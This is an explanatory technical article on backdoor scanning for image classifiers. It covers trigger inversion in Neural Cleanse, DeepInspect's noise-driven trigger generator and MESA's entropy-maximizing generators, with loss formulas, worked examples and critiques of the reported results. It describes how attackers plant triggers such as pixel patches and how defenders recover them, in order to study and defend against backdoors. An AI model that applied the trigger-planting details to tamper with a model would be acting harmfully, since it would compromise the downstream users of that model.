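# Generative models of trigger distributions for scanning backdoored image classifiers

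## Backdoor scanning, and why one recovered trigger may not be enough

A backdoor in an image classifier is behaviour that an attacker plants during training. The model classifies ordinary images correctly, but it assigns any image that carries a particular pattern or change, called the trigger, to a target class the attacker chose. Backdoor scanning checks whether a model has a backdoor without knowing the trigger or the target class. Most scanners try to reconstruct a trigger from the model itself, which is called trigger inversion, and most of these look for one pattern per class. A smaller family of methods, dating from about 2019, instead uses a generative model, a neural network that produces new samples, to generate many candidate triggers for the same classifier.

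Backdoor scanning exists because most people who use large classifiers don't train them from scratch. They download one from a public repository or pay another company to train it, and whoever trained it could have tampered with it.

### The scanning problem

In *Neural Cleanse*, Wang, Yao and colleagues backdoored a classifier for GTSRB, a German collection of traffic-sign photographs in 43 classes. They pasted a white square of 4 × 4 pixels into the bottom right corner of some of the 32 × 32 pixel training images, relabelled those images as one target class, and trained a network on the mixture. The network classified 96.51% of ordinary test images correctly, compared with 96.83% for a model trained the same way on clean data. With the white square in the corner, it assigned 97.40% of test images to the target class. This percentage is the attack success rate, the share of images from other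 classes that the model assigns to the target class once someone applies the trigger.

Suppose a carmaker receives this model with no history attached. Its engineers can run many test photographs through it and see nothing wrong. They have no clean version to compare it with, and an accuracy gap of a third of a percentage point would not be evidence of a backdoor anyway. Trying triggers at random is hopeless. Even if the engineers knew that the trigger was a 4 × 4 patch in that corner, there would be more than 10^115 possible colourings, and any of the 43 classes could be the target.

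The white square is a static trigger, which means the same pattern is used on every image. A sample-specific trigger varies with the image, so the change that makes the classifier label one stop sign as a speed limit sign may have no effect on another stop sign. Attackers can produce such triggers with their own small network, which generates a new pattern for each image.

Scanners also differ in what they need from the model's owner. With white-box access, the engineers have the model's weights and can compute exact gradients, which measure how much a small change to each pixel would raise or lower any class's score. With black-box access, they can only submit images and read the outputs. Wang and colleagues assume white-box access and a set of correctly labelled clean images.

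### Searching for one small pattern per class

Their method, which shares the name Neural Cleanse, is the usual baseline for trigger inversion. It describes a trigger by two arrays. The pattern *p* holds a colour for every pixel. The mask *m* holds one number between 0 and 1 for every pixel and determines how much of the pattern shows through. Applying the trigger to an image *x* gives the altered image

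*x′* = (1 − *m*) · *x* + *m* · *p*

with the multiplication done pixel by pixel. Where *m* is 0 the original pixel survives, and where *m* is 1 the pattern replaces it. For the white square, *m* is 1 on sixteen pixels in the corner and 0 everywhere else. Attackers tend to use only those two values, but the search also permits fractions, because gradient descent needs a quantity that it can change smoothly.

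For a candidate target class *t*, the method then solves

minimize over *m* and *p*: ℓ(*t*, *f*(*x′*)) + λ · ‖*m*‖₁, for all *x* in a set of clean images.

Here *f* is the suspect classifier, whose weights stay frozen. The first term ℓ is the cross-entropy, a standard classification loss that is small when *f* gives class *t* a high probability. The second term is the L1 norm of the mask, the sum of its entries, which for a mask of zeros and ones is the number of pixels the trigger covers. The weight λ sets the penalty per pixel, and Wang and colleagues adjust it during the search so that more than 99% of the clean images end up in class *t*. The result is roughly the smallest patch that almost always works. The search uses a single pair (*m*, *p*) for all images and runs once per class, which makes 43 searches for the traffic signs.

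The method rests on a premise about size. In a clean model, turning every kind of sign into a speed limit sign should take a lot of paint, because the patch has to outweigh everything else in the picture that points to the correct class. In a backdoored model the attacker has built a shortcut. If δ(*t*) is the smallest change that sends all images to class *t*, and |*T*| is the size of the planted trigger, Wang and colleagues expect

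δ(*t*) ≤ |*T*| ≪ δ(*i*) for every other class *i*.

The first inequality holds almost by definition, because if the planted trigger works on every input, the smallest change that does so cannot be larger than the trigger. The second assumes that attackers choose small triggers and that clean classes are hard to reach. If both assumptions hold, a median-based outlier test can pick out a class whose mask is abnormally small.

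The assumption holds on the traffic-sign model. The search finds a mask in the correct corner with an L1 norm of 14.71, compared with 16 for the planted square. Wang and colleagues flagged all six of the backdoored models they tested and none of the six clean counterparts. But the target class became harder to distinguish from the other 42 as they enlarged the white square, and beyond 14 × 14 pixels it no longer stood out.

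### What a single pattern misses

The recovered pattern usually differs from the planted one. Even in the easy cases, many pixels were not white where the attacker had used white. The mismatch was far larger in two face-recognition models with a different attack, which uses a trigger designed to excite chosen neurons. One of those triggers was a square covering 7% of the image, with a mask norm of 3,481. The search returned a patch elsewhere in the image that worked just as well, with a mask norm of 311.

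Wang and colleagues offer two explanations. The network may never have learned the trigger's exact shape and colour, and the size penalty removes pixels that the backdoor does not need. *UNICORN* (2023), a later inversion method, starts from the similar observation that a trigger close to the planted one also activates the backdoor. Qiao, Yang and Li (2019), in *Defending Neural Backdoors via Generative Distribution Modeling*, go further and report that planting a single trigger creates a continuous set of triggers that work.

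A mismatch between the recovered trigger and the attacker's hardly matters for a yes-or-no verdict, since any abnormally small pattern will do, but it can matter a great deal for repair. Wang and colleagues used the recovered patch to choose which neurons to delete from one of the face models. Deleting 30% of the neurons cut the patch's success rate to 10.1%, but the attacker's original trigger still worked 87.3% of the time. Retraining the model on images with the recovered patch and their correct labels was much more effective, cutting the original trigger's success rate to 3.7%. A repair can therefore work even when the recovered trigger looks wrong, but the patch alone doesn't reveal how much of the backdoor is left.

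An attacker can also plant several triggers for the same class. Wang and colleagues used nine triggers with the same target class, each a white square in a different position on the traffic signs. One run of the search found only one of them, but three rounds of searching and patching reduced the success rate of each trigger to below 5%. Repeating the search can therefore work, provided the defender continues after finding the first trigger.

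Sample-specific triggers are harder, because no fixed pair (*m*, *p*) describes them. *DISTIL* (Mirzaei, Taghavi and colleagues, 2025) measured how often scanners judge traffic-sign models correctly. Neural Cleanse scored 75.6% on models with a static patch of the kind described above and 51.9% on models whose triggers depend on the image. The second score is about what random guessing would achieve if half the models in the test are clean.

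### Clean models have working patterns too

Besides missing a backdoor or recovering it badly, a scanner can report one in a clean model, because normal training can leave a network with a similar weakness. *Universal adversarial perturbations* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues, 2016) showed that for a state-of-the-art classifier that nobody had tampered with, one can compute a single, barely visible change that causes most natural images to be misclassified.

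*Blind Backdoors in Deep Learning Models* (Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov, 2020) describes backdoors as a weaker version of universal adversarial perturbations. A backdoor attacker has to alter both the model and the image, whereas a universal adversarial perturbation needs only the image. Because of this similarity, a scanner's search for a pattern that sends every image to class *t* will tend to succeed whether or not the model has a backdoor, so finding such a pattern is no evidence of one.

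The original perturbations spread faintly over the whole image and push it into any wrong class, whereas a trigger is usually confined to a small area and aims for a particular class. But clean models can also have weaknesses that look much more like triggers. In *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models*, Tao, Wang and colleagues (2022) searched clean models for patches, using the same mask-and-pattern formula as above. In a standard network trained on ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs, they found a patch of about 22 × 22 pixels, 0.9% of the image, that sent 93.82% of the 50,000 validation images to one class. A deliberately planted patch that they show for comparison covered 4.6%. Across 56 normally trained models, most of them image classifiers, they found 315 such weaknesses, with at least one in every model.

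Tao and colleagues call these patches "natural backdoors" and keep the term universal adversarial perturbation for the faint, untargeted kind. In its wider sense, the term covers any single change that misleads an untampered model on most images, including these patches. Behind the vocabulary is a disagreement about whether a scanner should report natural weaknesses. Tao and colleagues argue that it should, because an attacker can exploit a natural weakness just as well as a planted one. Wang and colleagues defend their own false positives similarly. In one face model with 1,283 classes, they flagged 23 clean classes along with the infected one, and they regard the extra flags as useful warnings. This is reasonable if the carmaker wants to know whether the model is safe to use, but the extra flags are false alarms if it wants to know whether its supplier planted a backdoor.

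Neural Cleanse addresses the problem by comparing classes with each other. A pattern found for the speed limit class is not evidence of a backdoor on its own, but a pattern far smaller than those for the other 42 classes might be. The comparison can still fail if one clean class happens to have a very small natural patch and stands out, or if several classes have small patches, so that the planted one no longer stands out. *Universal Soldier* (2023), which builds a detection method on these perturbations, found in a toy experiment with handwritten digits that the search moved towards the digit's distinctive strokes for clean classes and towards the trigger for the backdoored one. But it warns that traffic signs and larger datasets may contain natural features strong enough to yield perturbations about as small as a trigger.

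A more flexible search does not solve this problem and may well make it worse, because a scanner that can express more kinds of trigger can also find more of them in clean models. Tao and colleagues also let the mask and pattern vary from image to image, and in another clean ImageNet network they found a rule for placing small patches that made the network classify every cat they tested as a bird. Chen, Fu and colleagues acknowledge in *DeepInspect* that their own generative scanner can learn a distribution of working triggers for a benign model just as it can for a backdoored one.

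### Three meanings of "trigger distribution"

The generative scanners all replace the single pair (*m*, *p*) with something that can produce many candidate triggers. The result is often called a distribution of triggers, a phrase used for three different objects.

DeepInspect uses a noise-driven generator, *G*(*z*, *t*), which takes a random noise vector *z* and a class *t* and outputs a perturbation. Chen and colleagues add this perturbation to an image *x* to get *x* + *G*(*z*, *t*). A new draw of *z* may give a new trigger, but because *G* does not take *x* as an input, the same trigger is added to every image for a given draw, whether the image shows a stop sign or a yield sign. The generator of Qiao and colleagues is also noise-driven. Chen and colleagues treat the static white square as the special case in which every draw gives the same trigger.

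*GangSweep* (Zhu, Ning and colleagues, 2020) feeds the generator the image itself. The altered image is *x* + *G*(*x*), so each picture gets its own trigger, and the "distribution" is the collection of triggers produced by running many pictures through *G*. Only an image-conditioned generator like this produces sample-specific triggers. DeepInspect's triggers can vary from draw to draw, but they are not sample-specific. An image-conditioned generator can still produce similar triggers for different images. Zhu and colleagues trained theirs against a digit classifier backdoored with a static trigger and the digit 8 as its target. For that class, it produced nearly the same mask from a picture of a 2 as from a picture of a 6, while for the clean class 0 the two masks looked quite different.

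Mirzaei and colleagues use a pretrained diffusion model instead of training a generator against the suspect model. A diffusion model turns random noise into an image through many small denoising steps. At each step, they adjust the image slightly to raise the suspect classifier's score for a candidate target class and lower its score for a chosen source class. The diffusion model's distribution over realistic images was fixed before anyone had seen the suspect classifier, and the classifier's gradients only steer samples towards one part of it. Starting again from fresh noise can give another candidate trigger. They test each candidate by adding the same finished pattern to many held-out images of the source class, so these triggers, too, are not sample-specific.

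## DeepInspect: one noise-driven generator for all classes

Like Neural Cleanse, DeepInspect checks whether the triggers for any class are abnormally small, but it produces those triggers with a generator instead of a search. Chen and colleagues assume that the defender has no clean data, so they first reconstruct substitute images from the suspect classifier. They then train a single generator that outputs a trigger for whichever class they request.

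### How the generator learns

For a noise vector *z* and a class *t*, the generator outputs a trigger Δ = *G*(*z*, *t*) with the same shape as an image. For the traffic signs, that means 32 × 32 pixels in three colour channels, or 3,072 numbers. One training step works like this:

1. Draw a random *z* and pick one of the classes at random as *t*.
2. Run *G* to get the candidate trigger Δ.
3. Add Δ to a substitute image *x* and feed the sum to the suspect classifier.
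4. Compute a loss from the classifier's output and the size of Δ.
5. Adjust the weights of *G* slightly to lower the loss, leaving the classifier's weights alone.

At first Δ is just noise, and the classifier still labels a stop sign as a stop sign. Over thousands of small updates, the gradient of the loss changes *G* so that it produces triggers that raise the score for class *t*. The gradient has to pass through the classifier to reach *G*, although Chen and colleagues present the method as black-box.

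The attacker's white square in the traffic-sign example replaces sixteen pixels regardless of their original values, while adding Δ shifts each pixel by a fixed amount. If 0 is black and 1 is white, a shift of 0.5 turns a black corner grey and a light grey corner white. An additive trigger can therefore only approximate the square across different images. That may be good enough, since backdoors often respond to triggers that only resemble the original.

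### The three losses

The first loss term is the negative log-likelihood of the target class:

L_trigger = average over *x* of −log *p*(*t* | *x* + *G*(*z*, *t*))

Here *p* is the probability the classifier assigns to class *t* for the altered image. The term is about 4.6 when *p* is 1% and about 0.05 when *p* is 95%. It serves the same purpose as the cross-entropy in Neural Cleanse.

Chen and colleagues call the second term an adversarial loss:

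L_GAN = average over *x* of (D_prob(*x* + *G*(*z*, *t*)) − 1)²

The stated purpose of the term containing D_prob is to stop the classifier from distinguishing the altered image from the original. DeepInspect never defines D_prob, which makes the term hard to interpret.

The third term limits the size of the trigger:

L_pert = max(0, ‖*G*(*z*, *t*)‖₁ − τ)

The L1 norm here is the sum of the absolute changes to all pixel values, and the defender chooses the threshold τ. The loss is called a hinge loss because it is flat up to τ and rises linearly above it.

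Suppose τ is 30 and the generator brightens a 4 × 4 patch by 0.75 in all three colour channels. That changes 48 values, so the norm is 48 × 0.75 = 36 and the hinge loss is 6. Brightening the patch by 0.6 gives a norm of 28.8, and brightening it by 0.3 gives 14.4, so the loss is zero in both cases. The term limits the total amount of change, wherever it occurs. Shifting all 3,072 values by about 3 brightness levels out of 255 would also give a norm of 36, but the change would be nearly invisible.

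The full loss is a weighted sum:

L = L_trigger + γ₁ · L_GAN + γ₂ · L_pert

Suppose that γ₁ is 0, γ₂ is 0.02, and the three patches above reach class *t* with probabilities of 95%, 90% and 80%. The strongest patch then has a total loss of 0.05 + 0.02 × 6 = 0.17, the middle one 0.11 and the weakest 0.22, so training favours the middle patch. Chen and colleagues choose the weights so that the finished triggers have an attack success rate of at least 95%.

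Neural Cleanse penalizes mask size however small the trigger already is, whereas DeepInspect stops penalizing size once the trigger is down to a threshold τ. If τ is too high, triggers for clean classes can also fall below it, and the loss no longer pushes the planted class's trigger to be smaller than theirs. Chen and colleagues don't report the thresholds they used.

### A GAN only in a loose sense

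Chen and colleagues describe their set-up as a conditional generative adversarial network (GAN) with the suspect classifier as its "fixed discriminator". In a standard GAN, as *Image-to-Image Translation with Conditional Adversarial Networks* (2016) explains, the discriminator learns to detect the generator's fakes while the generator learns to produce images that the discriminator cannot tell from real ones. A conditional GAN's generator also receives an input besides noise, which in DeepInspect is the class *t*.

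The suspect classifier doesn't fit this description. It stays fixed during the scan, so only the generator learns. It also wasn't trained to tell real images from fake ones. The traffic-sign model has an output for each kind of sign but none for "real". If D_prob means the probability of class *t*, then L_GAN falls as that probability rises, so it rewards the same thing as L_trigger. If D_prob means the highest probability of any class, L_GAN rewards confident answers, including ones for the wrong class. Under either reading, L_GAN wouldn't make the altered image look more real.

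The L_GAN term may be dispensable. According to its documentation, trojanvision's *model_inspection*, a later re-implementation, sets gamma_1 to 0 and gamma_2 to 0.02 by default. If these are the weights in the original formula, as their names suggest, the re-implementation leaves L_GAN out unless the user turns it on.

An earlier paper on attacking ordinary classifiers, *Generating Adversarial Examples with Adversarial Networks* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2018), uses nearly the same three-part loss but trains a real discriminator, a separate network that learns to tell altered images from originals. Its attacks on a digit classifier succeeded 98.3% of the time with the discriminator and 91.1% of the time with only the other two loss terms.

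It is less clear that a scanner would benefit. A discriminator for triggers would have to learn from real triggers, and the defender has none, as Qiao and colleagues point out. One could train it on whole images instead, but the only "real" images available to DeepInspect are its own reconstructions. In any case, a trigger can look unnatural, like a white square on a stop sign.

### One network instead of thousands of searches

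Searching class by class, as Neural Cleanse does, would take 2,622 searches for the largest face-recognition models that Chen and colleagues tested. DeepInspect instead gives the generator *G* the class *t* as another input and picks *t* at random at each training step. A single training run therefore covers all the classes, and the defender can get a trigger for any of them by running *G* once. The classes also share most of the generator's weights. If *G* learns which colours and edges the classifier responds to while producing triggers for one class, it can reuse some of that for others.

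The generator still needs enough training on each class to produce a good trigger for it, and with 2,622 classes, each comes up on average once in 2,622 draws. A class that gets too little training could end up with a larger trigger than it needs, which would make the size comparison less reliable. The classes also share one pair of weights, γ₁ and γ₂, whereas Neural Cleanse adjusts its size penalty separately in each search.

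Sharing a generator also doesn't make the classifier run any faster, and every training step has to go through it. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2022), two of whom had worked on DeepInspect, name this as the method's drawback in *An Adaptive Black-box Backdoor Detection Method for Deep Neural Networks*, writing that its runtime "increases significantly for large models".

### Handling large images

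For the digits and traffic signs, Chen and colleagues adapted a generator from a public conditional GAN implementation. Larger images need a generator with more layers, which they describe as unstable and too resource-intensive to train. A 224 × 224 colour photograph has 150,528 values, compared with 784 for a 28 × 28 greyscale digit.

DeepInspect solves this with an auto-encoder, a network whose encoder compresses an image into a much shorter list of numbers and whose decoder rebuilds the image from that list. DeepInspect trains the auto-encoder on the substitute images, then inserts the decoder between *G* and the suspect classifier. *G* then only has to output the short list, which the decoder expands to full size.

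The drawback is that *G* can only produce what the decoder can draw. The decoder learned to rebuild the reconstructed images, not white squares or watermarks, and it may have seen few examples. In their runtime tests, Chen and colleagues reconstructed five images per class, or about 13,000 for 2,622 classes of faces. Such a decoder might not be able to draw a trigger with sharp edges, but a cruder trigger would be enough for detection if it activated the same backdoor.

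### Five backdoored models and a perfect score

Chen and colleagues tested DeepInspect on five backdoored models. They made two with BadNets, the attack from the traffic-sign example. They made the other three with TrojanNN, the neuron-exciting attack from the face-recognition example, which partly retrains an existing model.

| Model | Classes | Image size | Attack | Trigger | Attack success rate |
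|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 10 | 28 × 28 | BadNets | 4 × 4 white square | 100.0% |
| GTSRB (traffic signs) | 43 | 32 × 32 | BadNets | 4 × 4 white square | 98.9% |
| ResNet-18 | 1,000 | 224 × 224 | TrojanNN | 40 × 40 pixels | 98.3% |
| VGGFace (faces) | 2,622 | 224 × 224 | TrojanNN | square, 7% of the image | 99.9% |
| VGGFace (faces) | 2,622 | 224 × 224 | TrojanNN | watermark, 7% of the image | 97.4% |

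They used the auto-encoder for the last three. They ran each experiment ten times, averaged the results, and declared a backdoor if the deviation factor, which measures how abnormally small a class's trigger is, exceeded 2. The five backdoored models scored between 3.15 and 6.91, and every clean counterpart scored below 2, so DeepInspect had no false positives or false negatives.

Five models is a small sample, however. A scanner that misses 30% of backdoored models would still catch all five about 17% of the time. Repeating each scan shows that the result is stable for those models, but gives little evidence about others. All five also have static triggers, so the test doesn't cover sample-specific ones.

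In a separate experiment, Chen and colleagues backdoored digit classifiers so that one trigger could lead to any of several target classes. DeepInspect detected the backdoor with three or five targets but missed it with seven. When seven of the ten classes are infected, a small trigger is no longer an outlier.

DeepInspect did much worse in an independent test. Pang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *TROJANZOO*, re-implemented it and ran it on ten backdoored models for each of eight attacks, mainly using CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. They kept the cutoff of 2, but the average anomaly index of the target class was between 0.01 and 0.76, depending on the attack. It was 0.54 for BadNets and 0.46 for TrojanNN, the two attacks that the original version had detected without fail.

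The re-implementation may not be faithful. Pang and colleagues list 20 training epochs "per label", which suggests that they trained for each class separately instead of for all classes together. They also list a 10% sample of the dataset, whereas the original uses reconstructed images. But real images should, if anything, make the task easier, so they are unlikely to explain the poor scores. The original result may well depend on tuning that doesn't carry over to other models.

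### Nothing rewards variety

The noise vector is there so that *G* can produce many different triggers for each class. Yet all three loss terms grade one trigger at a time, and none of them compares a trigger with the others. Let δ* be the trigger with the lowest loss for class *t*. Then for any generator,

average over *z* of L(*G*(*z*, *t*)) ≥ L(δ*),

because an average cannot be lower than the lowest possible value. A generator that returns δ* for every *z* reaches this minimum exactly. Variety costs nothing if several triggers are tied for the lowest loss, but it never improves the score. DeepInspect could therefore end up with a generator that ignores *z* and stores one trigger per class, which is roughly what Neural Cleanse produces.

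Other conditional generators have behaved this way. In early experiments for *Image-to-Image Translation with Conditional Adversarial Networks*, the generator received an image and random noise, and "simply learned to ignore the noise". *Toward Multimodal Image-to-Image Translation* (2017) explains that the training objective gave the generator little incentive to use the noise. This is only indirect evidence about DeepInspect, since those networks turned one kind of picture into another and were trained with a different loss.

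A closer precedent is *NAG* (Mopuri, Ojha and colleagues, 2017), which trained a noise-driven generator to produce universal adversarial perturbations and also replaced the discriminator with a frozen classifier. *NAG* warns that a loss that only rewards fooling the classifier may yield a limited set of perturbations, so it adds a second term, with equal weight, that pushes the classifier's outputs for different perturbations apart. Even with this term, the perturbations looked more varied with a noise vector of 10 numbers than with longer ones, such as 50 or 100. DeepInspect could not adopt the second term unchanged, because all triggers for class *t* are supposed to produce the same output.

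Chen and colleagues describe their generator's triggers as diverse, but they don't measure how much the triggers for a given class differ. This omission matters more for repair than for detection. Qiao and colleagues, whose aim was repair, included variety in their generator's training objective.

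## Covering the whole set of working triggers: entropy maximization in MESA

Qiao and colleagues found that when they repaired backdoored models with a single recovered trigger, the result depended heavily on which trigger the search happened to find. They therefore proposed the max-entropy staircase approximator (MESA), a group of generators that take random noise as input and together should cover every trigger the model responds to.

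### One planted trigger, many working ones

Qiao and colleagues backdoored a CIFAR-10 classifier with one 3 × 3 trigger and searched for it repeatedly from different random starting points. A 3 × 3 colour patch has 27 pixel values, so each possible patch is a point in a 27-dimensional space. The searches returned triggers from a continuous region of this space instead of converging on the original trigger, and many of them had a higher attack success rate than the original.

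The shape of the region of working triggers depends on the planted trigger, and the region can have separate parts. One model whose planted trigger was a black-and-white checkerboard also responded to the same checkerboard with black and white swapped, and to some patterns in between. A search for a single trigger can return only one of these patterns, and a model retrained to ignore that one may still respond to the others.

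Sun, Agarwal and Kolter (2020) found such alternatives by a different method in *Poisoned classifiers are not only backdoored, they are fundamentally broken*. They altered images until a noise-smoothed version of a backdoored classifier misclassified them, then cropped out suspicious-looking patches by hand. On a five-class ImageNet model whose planted trigger worked 72.6% of the time, one patch that looked very different from the trigger worked 89.2% of the time. Patches made in the same way from clean classifiers caused few errors, which suggests that the procedure finds the backdoor and not just a natural weakness.

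### Why an ordinary generative model can't learn the region

Training a GAN or a variational autoencoder (VAE), which learns to compress examples and rebuild them, requires a collection of working triggers. The defender has none, and even the attacker usually has only one.

The defender can, however, test any patch *x* by pasting it onto some images, running the classifier and measuring how strongly it favours the target class. The result, *F*(*x*), is a number between 0 and 1. Testing patches at random is hopeless here too, and Qiao and colleagues also consider Markov chain Monte Carlo, which explores a space in small random steps, impractical in so many dimensions.

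With white-box access, however, the defender can compute the gradient of *F* and train a generator to output patches that score well. A generator trained only for this can succeed by producing one excellent trigger over and over, as it can with DeepInspect's losses. MESA therefore trains each generator to produce as many different triggers as it can, requiring only that each one be good enough.

### Building the staircase

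The theory starts from an unknown probability density *f* over patches and assumes that a patch with a higher success rate is always more probable. In symbols, *F*(*x*) = *g*(*f*(*x*)) for some strictly increasing function *g*. MESA then works as follows:

1. Choose *N* success thresholds, β₁ = 1/*N*, β₂ = 2/*N* and so on up to 1.
2. For each threshold, let *X*ᵢ be the set of patches with *F*(*x*) > βᵢ. Each set contains the next one, since a patch that clears a high threshold also clears the lower ones.
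3. For each non-empty set, train a sub-generator *G*ᵢ whose outputs stay inside *X*ᵢ and have the highest possible entropy.
4. Combine the sub-generators by picking *G*ᵢ with probability γᵢ each time someone asks for a trigger.

Entropy measures how spread out a distribution is. Among all distributions confined to a region of volume *V*, the uniform one has the highest entropy, log *V*. A perfect *G*ᵢ would therefore have density 1/*V*ᵢ everywhere in *X*ᵢ and zero outside. Multiplying this density by e to the power of the entropy, which equals *V*ᵢ, gives 1 inside the set and 0 outside. Summing these values over all sub-generators counts how many thresholds a patch exceeds, and dividing by *N* gives a step function that stays within 1/*N* of *F*(*x*).

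Suppose *N* is 4, so the thresholds are 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1. No patch can score above 1, so the last set is empty and MESA skips it. Let the other three sets have volumes of 8, 4 and 1. A patch with *F* = 0.9 lies in all three, so its sum is 8 × 1/8 + 4 × 1/4 + 1 × 1 = 3, or 0.75 after dividing by 4. A patch with *F* = 0.3 lies only in the largest set and gets 0.25. To turn the sum into a probability distribution, MESA would pick among the three sub-generators with probabilities 8/13, 4/13 and 1/13.

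This mixture reproduces *F*. To reproduce *f*, the weights need a correction for the shape of *g*:

γᵢ ∝ e^*h*(*G*ᵢ(*Z*)) / *g*′(*g*⁻¹(βᵢ))

where *Z* is the random noise, *h* is the entropy and *g*′ is the slope of *g*. If *g* is a straight line, the slope is the same at every threshold and the correction drops out.

The problem doesn't determine *g*, though. The attacker planted a trigger, not a probability distribution, so the probability of a working trigger is a matter of definition, and Qiao and colleagues say that the defender may choose *g* freely. In their experiments they leave *g* unspecified, pick a few thresholds by hand, and either use one sub-generator alone or mix them with equal weights. In the example above, equal weights would make the patch with *F* = 0.9 eleven times as likely as the one with *F* = 0.3, instead of three times. The choice hardly matters for repair, because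 the model can unlearn the attacker's trigger as long as the sampled triggers come close enough to it.

### The loss in practice

No one can compute the sets *X*ᵢ or the entropy directly, so each sub-generator minimizes an approximate loss instead:

L = max(0, β − *F*(*G*(*z*))) − α · Î(*G*(*z*); *z′*)

Here *F* is the probability that the classifier assigns to the target class, since a count of successes has no useful gradient. The first term is a hinge loss, like DeepInspect's size penalty, but it penalizes low *F* instead of large triggers and is zero once *F* reaches β. All triggers above this threshold therefore have the same first-term loss, so the second term can spread them out.

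That second term is an estimate of the mutual information between the noise and the trigger, which is how much one can learn about the noise by looking at the trigger. The estimator comes from Belghazi, Baratin and colleagues (2018), in *Mutual Information Neural Estimation*. It uses a second network *T*, the statistics network, which takes a trigger and a noise vector and outputs a score. Some pairs are matched, meaning that the trigger came from that noise vector, and others are mismatched. The estimate is

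Î = (average of *T* over matched pairs) − log(average of e^*T* over mismatched pairs).

*T* learns to maximize this number by scoring matched pairs high and mismatched pairs low. If *G* outputs the same trigger for every noise vector, *T* cannot distinguish the two kinds of pair, and the best achievable estimate is 0. If different noise vectors lead to clearly different triggers, *T* can distinguish matched pairs from mismatched ones, and the estimate rises.

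Take β = 0.8 and α = 0.1, and suppose the generator's triggers reach the target class with a probability of 0.7. If *T* averages 2.5 on matched pairs and e^*T* averages 1.65 on mismatched ones, then Î = 2.5 − log 1.65 = 2.0, and

L = (0.8 − 0.7) − 0.1 × 2.0 = −0.1.

A generator that always returned one trigger whose probability was 0.95 would have a hinge loss of 0 and an estimate of 0, for a total loss of 0. The varied generator has a lower loss even though its triggers miss the threshold. Raising their probability to 0.8 without losing variety would lower its loss further, to −0.2.

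The networks are small. For 3 × 3 triggers, *G* takes 64 random numbers, passes them through a hidden layer of 512 units and outputs the 27 pixel values. *G* and *T* train together for 50 epochs.

### Is the second term really an entropy?

The theory calls for maximum entropy, but the loss contains mutual information. Qiao and colleagues connect the two with a standard identity. If *X* = *G*(*Z*) is the trigger, then

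I(*X*; *Z*) = *h*(*X*) − *h*(*X* | *Z*).

The last term is the uncertainty about the trigger that remains once the noise is known. Since *G* always turns the same noise into the same trigger, they set this term to 0, which leaves I(*X*; *Z*) = *h*(*X*). *Maximum Entropy Generators for Energy-Based Models* (Kumar, Ozair and colleagues, 2019) takes the same step for a generator of images.

The step is valid for discrete variables, where a quantity with only one possible value has an entropy of 0. But MESA treats pixel values as continuous, so their entropy is differential entropy, which behaves differently. A number spread evenly over an interval of width *w* has a differential entropy of log *w*, which is 0 for a width of 1, −2.3 for a width of 0.1 and −6.9 for a width of 0.001. As the interval shrinks to a single point, the entropy goes to minus infinity. *Exploring Adversarial Examples and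 Adversarial Robustness of Convolutional Neural Networks* (2022) works through both cases. In *Exploring bidirectional bounds for minimax-training of Energy-based models*, Geng, Wang and colleagues (2025) correct the value of *h*(*X* | *Z*) for the generator of Kumar and colleagues from 0 to minus infinity.

The mutual information is then infinite, as *Minimal Achievable Sufficient Statistic Learning* (2019) proves for networks with continuous inputs and outputs. A generator whose triggers differ by a thousandth of a brightness level can have the same infinite mutual information as one that covers the whole region of working triggers. Maximizing the true mutual information would not favour the wider coverage, so the proof that each sub-generator spreads evenly over its set does not carry over to the loss that Qiao and colleagues use.

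Computers store numbers with finite precision, though, so every variable is in practice discrete. Alemi and Fischer (2018) make this point in *GILBO* and calculate that rounding a random number between −1 and 1 to the usual 32-bit format leaves 26 bits of information. That makes the mutual information finite and the zero correct. But the entropy is then measured over distinct stored values, so two triggers that differ only in the last decimal place count as different.

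Geng and colleagues fix this more cleanly by adding random noise of a fixed strength σ to the generator's output. The uncertainty that remains once *z* is known is then the entropy of the noise, which is the same for every generator, so maximizing mutual information is equivalent to maximizing entropy. Differences between triggers that are much smaller than σ also add almost nothing to the mutual information. If one pixel value is normally distributed across triggers with standard deviation *s*, the mutual information is ½ log(1 + *s*²/σ²), which is about 0.005 when *s* is a tenth of σ and 2.3 when *s* is ten times σ. Qiao and colleagues don't add this noise.

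The method can still work because the generator is trained on an estimate of mutual information, which is better behaved than the true value. *T* is a small network with limited training, so it can only match triggers to noise vectors if the triggers differ noticeably. *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information* (McAllester, 2018) also shows a general limit, which is that a lower bound on mutual information that holds with high confidence for any distribution cannot grow faster than the logarithm of the number of samples.

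Tschannen, Djolonga and colleagues (2019) tested a similar situation in *On Mutual Information Maximization for Representation Learning*. They built networks whose true mutual information was the same for any weights. Maximizing the estimate still made the networks' outputs more useful for recognizing digits. Since the true value could not change, the improvement came from how the estimator was built.

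So the second term in MESA's loss is best read as a practical reward for variety. It doesn't guarantee that the generator will cover the region evenly or find every separate part of it. Kumar and colleagues report a somewhat encouraging result with a related estimator. Their generator produced all 1,000 combinations of three stacked digits, compared with 959 for a strong conventional GAN. But it learned from real images that contained all the combinations, whereas MESA has to find the inverted checkerboard without examples.

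### Too little variety, and too much

A generator's loss of variety is usually called mode collapse, and it is common even when there are plenty of training examples. Alemi and Fischer measured how much information 700 GANs carried from their noise to their images. For every training objective they covered, this information fell to nearly zero at some settings, meaning that the generator ignored its noise or produced only a few different images.

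Qiao and colleagues tested their remedy by changing α, the weight on variety, while keeping β at 0.8. They drew 2,000 triggers from each trained generator and plotted them in two dimensions:

- With α = 0, the triggers clustered at a few points. This is direct evidence that a generator trained only for success can lose its variety.
- With α = 0.1, they spread out and still worked.
- With α = 10, they spread too far, and many no longer activated the backdoor, so the average success rate was low.

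The loss explains the last result. With β = 0.8, a trigger that fails completely has a hinge loss of 0.8. The generator can offset this by raising the information estimate by only 0.08 if α is 10, but it has to raise the estimate by 8 if α is 0.1. Qiao and colleagues found that any value of α between 0.1 and 1 worked acceptably.

Qiao and colleagues also kept α at 0.1 and lowered β from 0.9 to 0.8 and then 0.5. The triggers covered a wider area each time, and each area mostly contained the previous one, which is consistent with the nested sets in the theory. The plots show roughly how far the triggers reach but not how evenly they are distributed, because they reduce 27 dimensions to two and leave out triggers that were very close to others.

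A low threshold β lets in many weak triggers, which makes the samples sparse, but a high one may exclude the attacker's own trigger. For example, if the attacker's trigger works 85% of the time, a generator with β = 0.9 is supposed to avoid it, although it may produce similar triggers that are stronger.

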